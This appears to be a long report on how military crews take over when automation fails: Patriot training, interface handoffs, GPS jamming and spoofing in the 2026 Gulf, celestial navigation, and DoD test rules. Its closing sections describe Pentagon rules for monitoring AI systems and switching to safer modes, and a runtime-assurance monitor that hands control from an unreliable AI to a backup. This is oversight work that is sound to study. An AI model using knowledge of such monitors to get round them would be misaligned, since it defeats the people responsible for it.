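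In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who studied the incidents for the Army, faults the Army for automating the system's control functions without enough thought for the job this left to people, and for training crews mainly through routine drills. Such drills teach a crew to carry out an engagement quickly, but not to question it.

In Hawley's view, supervising an automatic system takes more expertise than operating a simpler one. A supervisor has to know how the software classifies tracks, recognise the conditions in which it goes wrong, and overrule it within seconds after hours with nothing happening. Training for this would include many misleading cases, some where the right decision is not to fire. It would also take time and require people who stay in the job long enough to become experts, but armies tend to see automation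 as a way to cut training.

Hawley's argument fits the findings of the British board, but it is an expert's judgement on a few incidents. Nobody has measured whether crews trained in this way would shoot down fewer friendly aircraft than crews trained by drill. The battery that fired on the Tornado had little independent information to check the computer's label against, so even an expert might have fired. Distrusting the computer can also be dangerous, since a crew that hesitates over a real missile may die.

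### Designing the change of mode

Much of the trouble in these cases came from the way control changed hands, which designers can do something about.

Automation should fail obviously, as Bainbridge advised, and the alarm should identify what has been lost. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), by the aviation researcher Randall Mumaw, argues that the main job of human-factors specialists is to specify how an interface conveys what the automation is doing. This includes accidents in which the automation worked as designed. In slides on automation and awareness, Endsley cites an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees and instead commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. A display that made the two modes unmistakably different might have alerted them to the mistake, but an alarm for broken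 equipment would not have.

More information does not always help, because the crew has to read it. According to NASA slides on the lumberjack effect, transparency can reduce the harm when automation fails, while the Army laboratory advises against constant transparency in demanding flight. They may be referring to different kinds of transparency. The Army's extra panel showed a workload estimate and the reasons for handoffs. A crew in trouble needs to know whether the aid is working, what mode it is in and who has control. A designer can show that with a few large indicators and show the reasons later.

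Transferring control should take as few actions as possible and have the same effect every time. On the McCain, moving throttle control to another station took several steps on touch screens, and the crew could transfer one throttle, or the steering, by accident. In 2019 the Navy said it would go back to physical throttles on its destroyers. Side-by-side levers let everyone on the bridge see and feel whether the throttles match.

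Designers also have to decide which protections the fallback mode must keep. Engineers often remove them because a fallback that relies on the main computer will fail when that computer does. But some protections need no computer. A mechanical selector that can point to only one station would prevent two stations from controlling the steering at the same time, and a latch could keep two throttles together. Protections that need software could run on a separate, simpler processor, though this adds cost and another part that can break.

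The extra people that a fallback needs should be in place early. The McCain's captain was right that one sailor could not handle both steering and throttles in heavy traffic. But he added the second sailor in the middle of the strait, which was the worst time to change the controls, and the crew had not practised the change together. If the second sailor had taken the throttles in open water, the crew would have had time to notice that steering control had moved too.

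## Navigating without GPS, from jamming and spoofing to the sextant

When automation fails, one of the first jobs a military crew may have to take over is working out its own position. Most ships, aircraft and ground units get their position from the Global Positioning System (GPS), a set of 31 American satellites that broadcast the time and their own locations. A receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive, which gives its distance from that satellite. It needs four satellites to calculate its latitude, longitude, height and the error in its own clock. Other countries run similar systems, and engineers call them all global navigation satellite systems (GNSS).

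### A very weak signal

GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up. By the time a signal reaches the ground, its power is roughly 10^−16 watts, less than the background noise in the receiver. The receiver can pick it out only by matching it against a known pattern.

A GPS jammer needs little power because it is much closer to the receiver than the satellites are. Radio power falls with the square of the distance, so a jammer 20 kilometres from a ship, 1,000 times nearer than a satellite, delivers a million times more power for each watt it transmits. A receiver can tolerate some noise, but at that range a transmitter of a few watts is enough to drown out the ordinary civilian signal.

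The curve of the Earth limits how far a jammer on land can reach. If the jammer is 100 metres above the sea and the ship's antenna is 30 metres up, the horizon comes between them at about 34 nautical miles. (A nautical mile is 1,852 metres, and distances at sea below are in nautical miles.) To take GPS away from a ship in mid-ocean, an enemy would have to put a jammer on another ship, an aircraft or a satellite, or attack the GPS satellites or the ship's own equipment.

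### Why spoofing is harder on a crew

Jamming and spoofing are often used together. The navigation specialist Ramsey Faragher told Yachting Monthly that a powerful jammer first makes receivers lose the true satellites. The receivers then search for anything that resembles a satellite signal, find the spoofer's stronger one and lock onto it. Most current designs cannot detect that it is false.

The spoofing in the Strait of Hormuz in March 2026 was crude. Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can't trust their navigation screens* describes displays that showed supertankers moving in large circles on dry land. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told the magazine that the circles are probably a default setting in cheap spoofing equipment and that an experienced crew knows at once that such a position is wrong.

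Even a crew that recognizes the spoofing can't trust the reported positions of nearby ships. Large ships carry an automatic identification system (AIS), a radio beacon that broadcasts the ship's GPS position to everyone nearby. A captain in the strait may therefore see hundreds of ships displayed in the wrong places. Humphreys considers this more dangerous than captains losing their own position, because a supertanker needs kilometres to slow down or turn.

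GPS interference can also make a ship's clocks wrong. Ships use GPS to synchronise their clocks and some of their radar equipment, according to UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference*. A navigator who switches from GPS to another method may find that the other method also depends on GPS.

Careful spoofing is more dangerous than the circles because nothing on the screen looks odd. A U.S. Naval Institute article on overreliance on electronics mentions a test in which university researchers in Texas led a luxury yacht off its route with false GPS signals that gradually shifted its apparent position. The crew steered to correct an error that did not exist, so the yacht left its course while the chart showed it on track.

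### The Gulf in 2026

The war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began on 28 February 2026, has produced the largest recent set of cases of satellite navigation interference. Scientific American reported that thousands of vessels experienced interference in the first two weeks. Marina Civil's *GNSS disruption causing navigational challenges in the Strait of Hormuz*, a trade page, cites ship-tracking companies that counted more than 1,100 affected vessels in one 24-hour period in early March.

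The interference has continued. Reports of it in early August were below their March peak, according to the *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) from UK Maritime Trade Operations (UKMTO), a British office that collects reports from merchant ships. In late September the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026), a naval group that advises shipping, still listed recurring interference in the Gulf, which it called consistent with earlier reports. By November, jamming was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day and shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional techniques, according to Harding's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026).

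The November figure of 1,000 ships a day probably includes ships at anchor and in the wider Gulf, many of them counted again each day. US naval data showed about 30 transits of the strait a day in September, so 1,000 ships could not have been passing through it daily in November unless traffic had recovered enormously. Losing GPS could be disastrous for a tanker in the narrows, but it is an inconvenience for most of the ships counted.

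Missiles and drones have clearly done more harm than the interference. UKMTO counted 16 strikes by projectiles between 6 July and 7 August and judged that physical attack was a greater concern than electronic disruption. gCaptain's *Oil tankers pass through the Strait of Hormuz* reports that the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided in an area of intense jamming and AIS spoofing in June 2025, during an earlier round of fighting. Interference is a plausible cause, but ships also collide when GPS is working. Some vessels responded to the interference that month by moving only in daylight, when the crew could see.

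A speaker from a ship insurer, quoted in The Mission to Seafarers' *Prepare for the unexpected*, thinks most watchkeepers are managing well by going back to traditional ways of fixing their position. The opinion is informed, but an insurer sees accidents and claims, and would not hear about a crew that drifted three miles off course without an accident.

GPS interference also happens outside war zones. On the night of 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching the Port of Long Beach, California, got on the radio during an episode that Haley and Goward (2026) describe in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*.

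### Ukraine and the Alaska drone trial

Russia and Ukraine have both jammed and spoofed GPS heavily, and other armies have studied the war for lessons. The official in charge of the US Army's navigation modernisation told Demarest that the Army wanted to know how long, and how confidently, soldiers could operate without GPS (*Suppressed GPS in Ukraine fuels development of US Army navigation tech*, 2023). In September 2023 the Army signed a $318 million contract for receiver cards that use a more jam-resistant military signal.

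Many of the first American drones that Ukraine received failed because they were outdated or easy to jam, according to Chris Bonzagni, a consultant quoted in Stockman's *Drones are key to winning wars now. The U.S. makes hardly any*. Bonzagni has an interest in this claim because he earns his living helping drone companies test in Ukraine, but a trial in Alaska in June 2025 gave it some support.

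The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, paid for prototypes of long-range attack drones meant to find a target without GPS or a human operator. Two companies, AeroVironment and Dragoon, flew theirs for four days while soldiers tried to jam them. Neither performed well under jamming, Defense News' *Jammed and confused* (2025) reported from the range. One AeroVironment drone crashed into a hill. Another hit its target using GPS, but Stockman reports that the company's prototype never hit one after soldiers blocked the signal. Dragoon's drone overshot a target and burned on the second day. On the last day, Dragoon hit an armoured vehicle, but not the intended one.

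The jamming was weaker than these drones would face in a war. C4ISRNET's *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (2025) reports that much of the soldiers' equipment was over 20 years old and had little effect at first. It worked better after the second day, when the soldiers concentrated on jamming satellite navigation instead of the drones' control links. Most of the companies at the event had never flown their systems outside a laboratory, so some of the failures came from immature engineering. The official running the project said it was too early to separate the effects of jamming from software faults.

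These results come from two prototypes and a handful of flights, too few to show that drones cannot navigate without GPS. But they show why a fallback needs to be tested under jamming, even when it was the main purpose of the design. A drone also has nobody aboard to look out of the window, so if its fallback fails, it has no other way to navigate.

### The order of fallbacks

A crewed ship or aircraft that loses GPS can try several other methods. The usual order is only a guide, because the next choice depends on the equipment on board and whether land is in sight.

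**Military GPS.** The newest military signal, called M-code, is encrypted, which makes it much harder to fake, and newer satellites will be able to concentrate its power on one region to overcome jamming. A crew that keeps this signal still knows its position to within metres. But the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, warned in its fiscal 2025 report *Global Positioning System (GPS) Enterprise* that full M-code was not yet available for operations. The new ground control system it needs was originally due in 2016, but the Space Force did not accept it from the contractor until July 2025. Engineers were still fixing problems with the receiver on the Navy's Arleigh Burke destroyers, and a test at sea was planned for fiscal 2027.

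An inertial navigation system measures every acceleration and turn, and adds them up to calculate how far the vehicle has moved from a known starting point. It receives no outside signal, so nobody can jam it, but small errors accumulate. If its gyroscopes drift by 0.01° an hour, the position error grows by about 0.6 nautical miles an hour, because one degree of arc on the Earth's surface is 60 nautical miles. A common rule of thumb for aircraft is one nautical mile an hour. Large ships and submarines carry better systems that drift much more slowly.

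Many inertial systems use GPS to correct their drift. If a spoofer shifts the GPS position slowly enough, the corrections pull the inertial position along with it. To use inertial navigation as an independent check, the crew has to run it without those corrections.

**Radar and visual fixes.** Near land, a navigator measures the direction or distance of charted landmarks and draws each measurement as a line on the chart. The ship is where the lines cross. A bearing that is wrong by 1° puts the line 0.17 miles off when the landmark is 10 miles away, and half that at 5 miles. Errors do not build up over time, because each fix starts afresh. Radar also shows where other ships really are, which AIS cannot do under spoofing.

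With no landmarks, the navigator uses dead reckoning, working forward from the last known position using course, speed and time. *Ships must practice celestial navigation* (O'Donnell and Chlaupek, 2025) gives the example of a ship that steers 1° off course for 12 hours at 16 knots. It covers 16 × 12 = 192 nautical miles and ends up 192 × sin 1°, or about 3.4 nautical miles, to one side of its intended track.

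Currents usually matter more. An unnoticed half-knot current that pushes the same ship sideways for 12 hours adds an error of 0.5 × 12 = 6 miles. If both errors act in the same direction, the ship is 9.4 miles from where its crew believes it to be. That distance is harmless in the middle of the Pacific, but it is about half the width of the Strait of Hormuz at its narrowest.

**Celestial navigation.** The navigator measures the height of the sun, moon, planets or stars above the horizon and uses the measurements to calculate the ship's position. A skilled navigator can get within about 1.5 miles of the ship's true position, according to a Naval Academy instructor quoted in the Associated Press article *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*. Like a radar fix, a celestial fix removes the error that has built up since the last fix.

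| Method | Typical error | After 12 hours with no new fix |
|---|---|---|
| Military GPS | Metres | No growth while the signal lasts |
| Inertial, aircraft type | About 1 mile per hour | About 12 miles |
| Radar or visual bearing, 1° wrong | 0.17 miles at a distance of 10 miles | Depends on the method used in between |
| Dead reckoning at 16 knots, 1° off course with a half-knot current | About 0.8 miles per hour | About 9 miles |
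| Star fix | About 1.5 miles | Depends on the method used in between |

Engineers are also working on replacements for GPS, such as receivers that navigate by mobile-phone masts or by variations in the Earth's magnetic field.

The accuracy of a fallback method also limits what spoofing a crew can detect. If dead reckoning could be off by 6 miles, a GPS position 4 miles from the dead-reckoning position is no reason for alarm. Spoofing that shifts the ship's apparent position at half a knot looks just like a current. A star fix or a radar bearing reduces the uncertainty. This is why the U.S. Coast Guard's 2016 navigation standards, quoted in the U.S. Naval Institute article, tell crews to verify every fix by "all means available" instead of waiting until GPS seems to have failed.

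In June 1995, the cable to the GPS antenna on the cruise ship Royal Majesty came loose soon after the ship left Bermuda for Boston. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, and the display kept showing a neat track. The error grew by an average of half a nautical mile an hour, and about 34 hours later the ship ran aground near Nantucket, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation. Some electronic charts still switch to dead reckoning when they lose GPS, and the crew may not notice unless someone has set the right alarms.

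Humphreys told Scientific American that the receivers on many merchant ships are about 15 years out of date, and that a tablet computer with a modern chip might do better. Insurers have not approved this fallback, however, and might refuse to pay after a collision if the crew had relied on it.

### Working a star sight

At any moment, each star is directly overhead at one spot on the Earth. The star appears one minute of arc lower for each nautical mile between a ship and that spot. The star's angle above the horizon, which navigators call its altitude, therefore gives the ship's distance from a known place.

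The navigator measures a star's altitude with a sextant, a hand-held instrument that uses mirrors to bring the star's image down to the horizon. The navigator notes the exact time, then corrects the reading for instrument error, the height of the deck above the sea, and the bending of light in the air.

The next step is to calculate the altitude that the star would have if the ship were exactly where dead reckoning puts it. This takes three angles:

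- L is the assumed latitude, here 30° north.
- d is the star's declination, which is the latitude of the spot directly beneath it, here 20° north. A printed almanac gives it.
- LHA is the local hour angle, which is how far west of the ship that spot lies, measured in longitude. Here it is 40°. The navigator works it out from the almanac, the time and the assumed longitude.

The calculated altitude, Hc, follows from

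sin Hc = sin L × sin d + cos L × cos d × cos LHA

With these numbers,

sin Hc = (0.5000 × 0.3420) + (0.8660 × 0.9397 × 0.7660) = 0.1710 + 0.6234 = 0.7944

so Hc is 52.6°, or 52°36′.

Suppose the corrected sextant reading is 52°41′. The star is 5 minutes of arc higher than it would be at the assumed position, so the ship is 5 nautical miles closer to the point directly beneath the star. A similar calculation gives the star's direction, here 264°, slightly south of due west. The navigator marks a point 5 nautical miles from the assumed position in that direction and draws a line through it at right angles to that direction. The ship is somewhere on this line, which runs almost north and south.

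One sight cannot narrow the position further. The star is 52°41′ above the horizon at every point 2,239 miles from the spot beneath it, and those points form an enormous circle. The line on the chart is a piece of that circle short enough to look straight. The navigator in this example has a good idea of the ship's longitude but has learned almost nothing about its latitude.

A second star, in a different direction, gives a second line, and the ship is where the two cross. Stars about 90° apart work best, because an error of one mile in one line then moves the crossing point by one mile. If they are only 20° apart, the same error moves it by 1/sin 20°, or 2.9 miles. Navigators like to have a third star because two lines nearly always cross somewhere, even if one is wrong. If three lines form a large triangle, somebody has made a mistake.

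### Clocks, clouds and waiting

The star sight depends on accurate time because the Earth turns 15° an hour, or one minute of arc every four seconds. If the ship's clock is four seconds wrong, the calculated longitude is wrong by one minute of arc, which is one mile at the equator. At 30° north, where lines of longitude are closer together, the same error is 0.87 miles. If the clock is a minute wrong, the calculated position at that latitude is off by 13 miles.

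Ships now often take their time from GPS, so a crew that takes accurate star sights could still be timing them with a clock that an enemy has shifted. An independent clock solves this only if somebody checks it and records its error beforehand. If a clock gains half a second a day and nobody notices, it will be four seconds fast after eight days.

The other limits are harder to avoid. The navigator has to see the stars and the horizon at the same time, which with an ordinary sextant is possible only briefly around dawn and dusk. During the day, the sun provides one line of position at a time. The navigator can take another sun sight some hours later and shift the first line forward by the distance the ship has covered, but any dead-reckoning error in those hours carries into the fix. When cloud covers the sky, no fix is possible.

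These limits make the sextant a tool for the open ocean. A position accurate to 1.5 miles, twice a day, would be almost useless to a tanker in the Strait of Hormuz, where the crew needs radar, binoculars and a good lookout. The Gulf interference and the episode off Long Beach both affected ships near land. Crews who have recently lost GPS mostly needed ordinary skills such as using radar and keeping a lookout, although public discussion of losing GPS tends to focus on celestial navigation.

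### The voyage of the USS Essex

In February 2022 the amphibious assault ship USS Essex sailed more than 1,800 miles from Hawaii to San Diego by celestial navigation. The bridge team used no electronic navigation equipment and did its calculations by hand. Caroline Stanton Chlaupek was the ship's navigator, and Walter O'Donnell, who runs the Navy's course for ship navigators, sailed with them.

O'Donnell and Chlaupek report that the ship was 5 miles off its planned track at the end of the first day. It stayed within 2 miles for the rest of the voyage, and within 1 mile near the end. The team routinely went 12 hours overnight without a fix, and twice went more than 15 hours because of cloud. When they changed course after an evening fix, they had to wait until morning to learn whether the change was right. They found the waiting "gut-wrenching" after years of continuous, precise positions.

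The method was also labor-intensive. The two of them were on or near the bridge for about 18 hours a day, and the calculations alone took three to four hours daily. In wartime, a ship's navigator would also have other duties.

The voyage shows that a crew can cross an ocean this way, but it is a poor guide to how an ordinary ship would do. The Essex had one of the Navy's leading instructors aboard, and the bridge team had practised on two earlier ocean crossings, comparing its plots with GPS, so almost no time had passed between practice and the voyage. The team also knew when the electronics would go dark, so it did not have to notice a failure. Sailors elsewhere in the ship were still watching GPS, ready to warn the navigator if the ship strayed more than 10 miles.

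The published distances show how far the ship was from its planned track, not the error in its star fixes. A ship with a bad fix can still be on track by luck. O'Donnell and Chlaupek explain that the crew logged the ship's GPS position while the navigation team worked without it, so the Navy could measure the team's skill directly by comparing each star fix with the GPS position at that time. The destroyer USS Porter made a similar Atlantic crossing in June 2023, so there should be at least two such logs.

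### How the US Navy dropped the skill and brought it back

Accounts of when the US Navy stopped teaching celestial navigation give dates from 1998 to 2006. They mostly describe different schools and different stages of the cuts.

The Naval Academy, which trains about a thousand new officers a year, cut its required course in celestial navigation in 1998 but kept some lessons, the Associated Press reports. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), an official Navy account, says the Academy removed the subject in 2006. The two dates are consistent if the remaining lessons ended in 2006. The Navy's training programme at civilian universities (NROTC) stopped teaching celestial navigation in 2000. The Navy also began replacing sextants and paper charts with computers that year, according to Michigan Public's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers*.

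| Year | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1998 | The Naval Academy cuts its full course and keeps some lessons |
| 2000 | NROTC stops teaching the subject, and ships begin to replace sextants and charts |
| 2006 | The Academy drops the subject entirely, and the Navy ends training in the fleet |
| 2011 | Training returns for ship navigators |
| 2015 | The Academy brings back three hours of theory |
| 2015 to 2017 | Training returns for enlisted navigation specialists and junior officers |

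The dates in the last row are the least certain. *Written in the Stars*, a DVIDS story from the aircraft carrier Eisenhower, says the schools for ship navigators and enlisted quartermasters (the sailors who assist the navigator) brought celestial navigation back in 2015. But a Navy spokeswoman told the Associated Press that year that enlisted training would start the following fall, and that navigators had been receiving training since 2011. O'Donnell and Chlaupek give 2017 for basic topics in junior officers' and quartermasters' courses, but the article they cite for that date is from February 2016. The Navy may have announced the change in 2015 and carried it out over the next two years.

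The cuts made sense at the time because GPS was far more accurate, the new electronic chart system was complicated, and training time was limited. The head of Navy training told Michigan Public that "we don't have infinite training time available". By 2015 the chart system was easier to use, which freed some training time, and the Navy was more worried about jamming and cyberattacks.

The new lessons restored only three hours of theory. Midshipmen had previously practised with the sextant and worked through as many as 20 figures for each star. The Associated Press noted that the new lessons would not make anyone skilled with the sextant. Arneson adds that nearly 600 midshipmen a year also encountered celestial navigation on summer training cruises.

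The gap in teaching may matter more than the short course. Bainbridge feared that automated plants still relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. Many Navy officers who joined in 2006 never learned celestial navigation at the start of their careers. They are now senior enough to command ships, and they decide how much time their navigators spend on it. In gCaptain's *CELNAV US Merchant Marine Cadets Help Navy Knock Rust Off Sextants*, an officer on the destroyer USS Benfold admitted to being "pretty rusty" and asked four visiting cadets from the U.S. Merchant Marine Academy to help the ship's quartermasters navigate from Japan to Guam. The academy had never stopped teaching celestial navigation.

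The Coast Guard went through a shorter version of the same cycle. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, its academy dropped celestial navigation from 2005 to 2008 and later restored it within a general navigation course. Coast Guard rules require crews of the largest ships to stay proficient, but by the article's account, most of their sextants are handled more for annual inventories than by watch officers.

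### What navigators have to do now

The US Navy still teaches the skill. In a 2026 Department of War story, O'Donnell teaches future ship navigators at Newport, Rhode Island, to combine radar fixes with paper charts. The story says that ships routinely go to areas where an enemy could deny or spoof GPS. The surface fleet's navigation manual tells crews to be ready for this. Since 2015 it has also required every ship to complete a celestial "day's work", a set routine of sights and calculations, each day.

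Few ships seem to follow that rule. O'Donnell has asked more than 1,000 students on the navigators' course whether they had ever done a day's work, and fewer than half said yes. Most admitted that celestial navigation is the first thing they drop when administrative work piles up. The questions were informal and the students had not yet finished the course, so the exact share is unreliable. But the students were navigators or about to become navigators, and an instructor who asks about a required task is more likely to hear too many yeses than too few. Some ships do keep up celestial navigation, including the Eisenhower, whose crew practised it every day.

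Merchant officers face a more definite test. Massachusetts Maritime Academy's *NVIC Method* requires candidates to measure the altitudes of three stars in one twilight, each within 2 minutes of arc of the assessor's answer. The academy's 2025 version sets a tolerance of 1 minute for the noon sun. An error of 2 minutes moves a line of position by 2 nautical miles, and two such lines crossing at right angles could give a position 2.8 nautical miles out. Officers who will work only near the coast are exempt. The test measures officers' skill when they qualify, but not how much of it they retain five years later.

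People tend to quickly forget long mental procedures such as a star sight. A printed form that lists the steps helps. The Navy also has a computer program, STELLA, that does the calculations instantly. According to *Chapter 19 Sight Reductions*, part of the standard American navigation manual, STELLA's calculations are accurate to about 30 metres, so nearly all the error in a fix comes from the person holding the sextant.

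STELLA makes the fallback much more practical. Jamming does not affect it, and it would have saved the Essex team three or four hours a day. But it can hide a lack of practice with the sextant. A sailor in DVIDS's *Celestial Navigation on USS Patriot (MCM 7)* says that at navigation school "they just give us the problems, the sextant measurements", which students type into the program. That exercise covers only the calculation, which the computer already does well. A student who has never measured a star's angle above the horizon from a rolling deck has yet to learn the hard part, and may not recognise a bad reading when the program turns it into a precise position.

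The public evidence of the Navy's skill in celestial navigation consists mainly of two successful voyages by prepared crews and an instructor's question about practice. It suggests the Navy could cross an ocean without GPS if it had time to prepare. A ship that lost GPS without warning would more likely have a navigator who had learned the method in a classroom and rarely used it since. The Essex team had practised for months and was still off by 5 miles on the first day, so an unprepared crew should expect larger errors.

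### Soldiers, maps and sense of direction

On land, a soldier without GPS goes back to map and compass. The soldier walks on a compass bearing, keeps track of distance (often by counting paces), and checks the result against hills, roads and streams. Errors build up as in dead reckoning. Someone who walks 2 kilometres on a bearing that is 3° wrong ends up about 105 metres to one side, which is enough to miss a track junction in a forest at night. Matching the map to the ground corrects the error, as a radar fix does at sea, but only if the soldier has been paying attention to the ground.

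GPS might weaken that attention. Seck (2026), in *Is GPS reliance making troops less observant?*, reported that the University of Texas at Arlington was about to begin a year-long, $200,000 Pentagon-funded study of this. The psychologists Steven Weisberg and Hunter Ball planned to put people in virtual-reality simulations, with and without navigation aids, and measure what they observed and remembered. They hoped to find display designs that keep people thinking and to learn whether some people come to depend on an aid more than others.

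There is good reason to expect an effect. Casner's airline pilots had no trouble tuning a radio beacon but lost track of where they were without the computer's map, and people in other experiments who let a system choose their route were slower to take over when it failed. A soldier who follows an arrow on a screen is in a similar position. The loss of skill might be small if the screen shows a map that the soldier has to interpret, and larger if it only shows when to turn.

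Virtual reality experiments can show whether an aid draws people's attention away from their surroundings during a task. They are less suited to showing whether years of GPS use weaken a person's sense of direction. People who get lost easily have more reason to use GPS, so comparing heavy and light users would make GPS look harmful even if it had no effect. Researchers could avoid this problem by testing recruits when they join, randomly assigning some units to regular map-and-compass work, and testing everyone again a year later without GPS.

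## What defence test rules require of fallback modes

The Navy's rule about daily star sights applies to crews at sea. Test rules apply earlier, when a military is deciding whether a new system is fit for use, which is a good time to find out what the crew can do when the system fails. In the United States, Department of Defense directives, instructions and manuals bind every part of the department, while its guidebooks only give advice.

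### Testing systems that use AI

The main rules for operational tests of AI are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). The manual defines an AI-enabled system broadly enough to include an ordinary office application, so it covers decision aids as well as drones.

Testers must evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it before it harms the mission. They must also evaluate how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it is outside the conditions in which it should work. These requirements cover noticing a failure and beginning to take over. But a crew could meet the standard by switching off the AI and abandoning the mission, because nothing in the manual requires them to complete it without the AI.

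A demanding test team could argue that another provision does. Testers must combine the live system with simulation to explore failures safely and learn how effective the system is in "degraded states". Operational effectiveness means how well typical users can accomplish their missions with a system, so measuring it in a degraded state arguably means attempting missions in that state. However, the provision sets no pass mark, and a degraded system may still have a working AI. The simulation may not involve real people either. In a virtual simulation, people operate simulated equipment, but a constructive one simulates the people too, so it includes skill loss only if a programmer builds it in.

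Testers must also support the monitoring of AI systems in service, for example through automatic alerts, ways to disengage the AI, and the ability to go back to an earlier version or a safer mode. Going back to an earlier version helps if a bad software update caused the problem, but not if a jammer did, because the old version needs the same data link. A safer mode could mean manual control, but the test manual leaves that choice to designers.

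Each programme writes its own test strategy under a separate manual, 5000.100. For an AI system, the strategy must include a plan for evaluating how people and the machine work together. A programme could use that plan to commit to a test with the AI switched off, but Manual 5000.101 does not require such a test.

The manual extends testing into a system's years in service, when skill decay would appear. Planners must consider which changes, such as new sensors, data or threats, would require them to test again. Testers must also watch for data drift, in which the data an AI receives gradually stops resembling the data it was trained on. The manual has no equivalent check on the crew. A system could therefore pass its test with operators who had done the job by hand until the year before, and still be in service ten years later with operators who had never done it by hand.

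The manual does not apply to generative AI, which produces text or images, or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which actions lead to success. The department plans to update the manual once methods for testing these systems mature. Until then, they fall under the general instruction on operational testing, without the AI manual's specific requirements. The exclusion covers Claude, which Pentagon staff had to start giving up in 2026. Although the manual excludes generative AI, test plans must still allow for "hallucinations", a fault associated mainly with such systems.

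In July 2026, DOT&E, the operational test office, still presented the December 2024 manuals on its web page *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*. It is likely to revise them, because it promised in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) to "reexamine and overhaul" its test policies and manuals.

### Weapons that must stop or ask

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, sets additional rules for weapons. It covers weapons that select and attack targets on their own, as well as semi-autonomous weapons, including those that only point out or rank targets for an operator. It does not apply to unarmed vehicles or to anything that is not a weapon system, so it leaves out most navigation aids and planning software.

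A weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator before continuing. If jamming has cut the link to the operator, the weapon cannot get that input and must stop.

This fallback is sensible when the main danger is attacking the wrong target. It helps less when a crew needs the weapon to defend itself. A Patriot crew that shuts the system down to avoid hitting a friendly aircraft still has to deal with any real incoming missile.

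The directive lists jamming, spoofing and poor communications among the possible causes of failure. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level "while meeting mission objectives". It does not mean never attacking, so a designer cannot comply by building a weapon that always stops. But the directive sets no standard for how well a crew must perform its mission once the automation fails.

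The 2012 version of the directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if they lost their communications link, they could attack only targets that an operator had already selected. The 2023 version does not state this rule, but its definitions imply a similar limit. A drone designed to choose its own targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode, so it generally needs approval from three senior officials before development and again before it enters service. Exceptions include some weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden attacks.

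The directive is more specific about handing over control. Operators must be able to see which actions they need to take and which the system will take. They also need clear information about its status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The crew of the USS John S. McCain needed such information about their steering, but the directive would not have applied because the steering was not a weapon.

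The 2023 wording may no longer be current. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on June 5, 2026 ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year.

### Testing under attack

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.99, *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), sets the rules for testing against jamming and other attacks. It applies to military systems of all kinds, including navigation equipment and older automation without AI. Operational testers must use trained operators and realistic threats, which can include electronic attack, cyberattack and physical damage.

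Testers evaluate whether users can detect and identify a threat, respond to it, and limit the harm from a weakness in the system. They also evaluate whether operators and maintainers can recover from an attack during the mission and afterwards. Recovery during the mission is the harder standard, because a crew that regains GPS the next day may already have missed its target.

These provisions come closer to testing a fallback than those in the AI manual, but they allow different kinds of recovery. A crew can recover by restoring its GPS signal with a better antenna or by finishing the mission with a map and compass, but only the second shows any manual skill.

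Testers must also find the thresholds up to which a system can support its missions, with a stated likelihood of success. For instance, they might find that a drone team completes 90% of its missions up to a certain strength of jamming but only half above it. A commander could use that threshold to decide when to stop relying on the aid. To learn how well the team does without the aid, testers would have to keep the mission going after the aid failed.

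This manual calls for threats that reflect the latest intelligence. The outdated jamming equipment in the 2025 Alaska drone trial would probably not have met that standard, though the trial was not a formal operational test.

A programme must repeat its cooperative tests, such as searches for security weaknesses, for each major decision about buying the system. Adversarial tests, in which testers act as the enemy, are more likely to catch a crew by surprise, but whether the programme must repeat them too depends on how the department is buying the system.

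### Advice for developmental testers

One of the department's guidebooks on developmental testing covers autonomous systems, but it excludes both decision aids that do not physically act and the automation of individual tasks in crewed systems. These exclusions cover most of the aids that military crews would have to work without if automation failed.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) fills part of the gap. It covers machine learning (software that learns from examples) in any system that uses it. It does not focus on systems whose only AI follows rules written by people, because ordinary software tests can handle those. Patriot's rule-based classification software in 2003 would probably have been in that group.

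The guidebook warns that a machine-learning model can go wrong after a tiny change in its input, and that its bad results may be scattered throughout the conditions in which it normally works. An aircraft's performance usually changes smoothly until it nears a known limit, which gives the pilot some notice. The guidebook therefore advises testers to measure worst-case performance separately from average performance, and to search actively for failures. Such failures can make an AI aid hard to take over from, because an operator who has seen it work well in similar conditions may have little reason to expect the next result to be wrong.

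The guidebook's most useful advice on fallbacks concerns a design called runtime assurance. A monitor checks the AI's input and output as it works. If it judges the AI unreliable at that moment, it switches to a less capable but more dependable alternative, which can be another program or a person. The guidebook lists what testers will need to verify:

- The monitor can tell in real time when the AI is dependable and when it is not.
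- The switch to the alternative, and back again, is timely and reliable.
- The alternative performs the mission adequately in the cases in which it takes over.
- The parts do not interact in harmful ways.
- If a person is the alternative, attention, fatigue, response time and bias do not cause problems in the planned use.

This list covers noticing the failure, taking over and doing the task. Unlike the AI manual, it includes the requirement to perform the mission.

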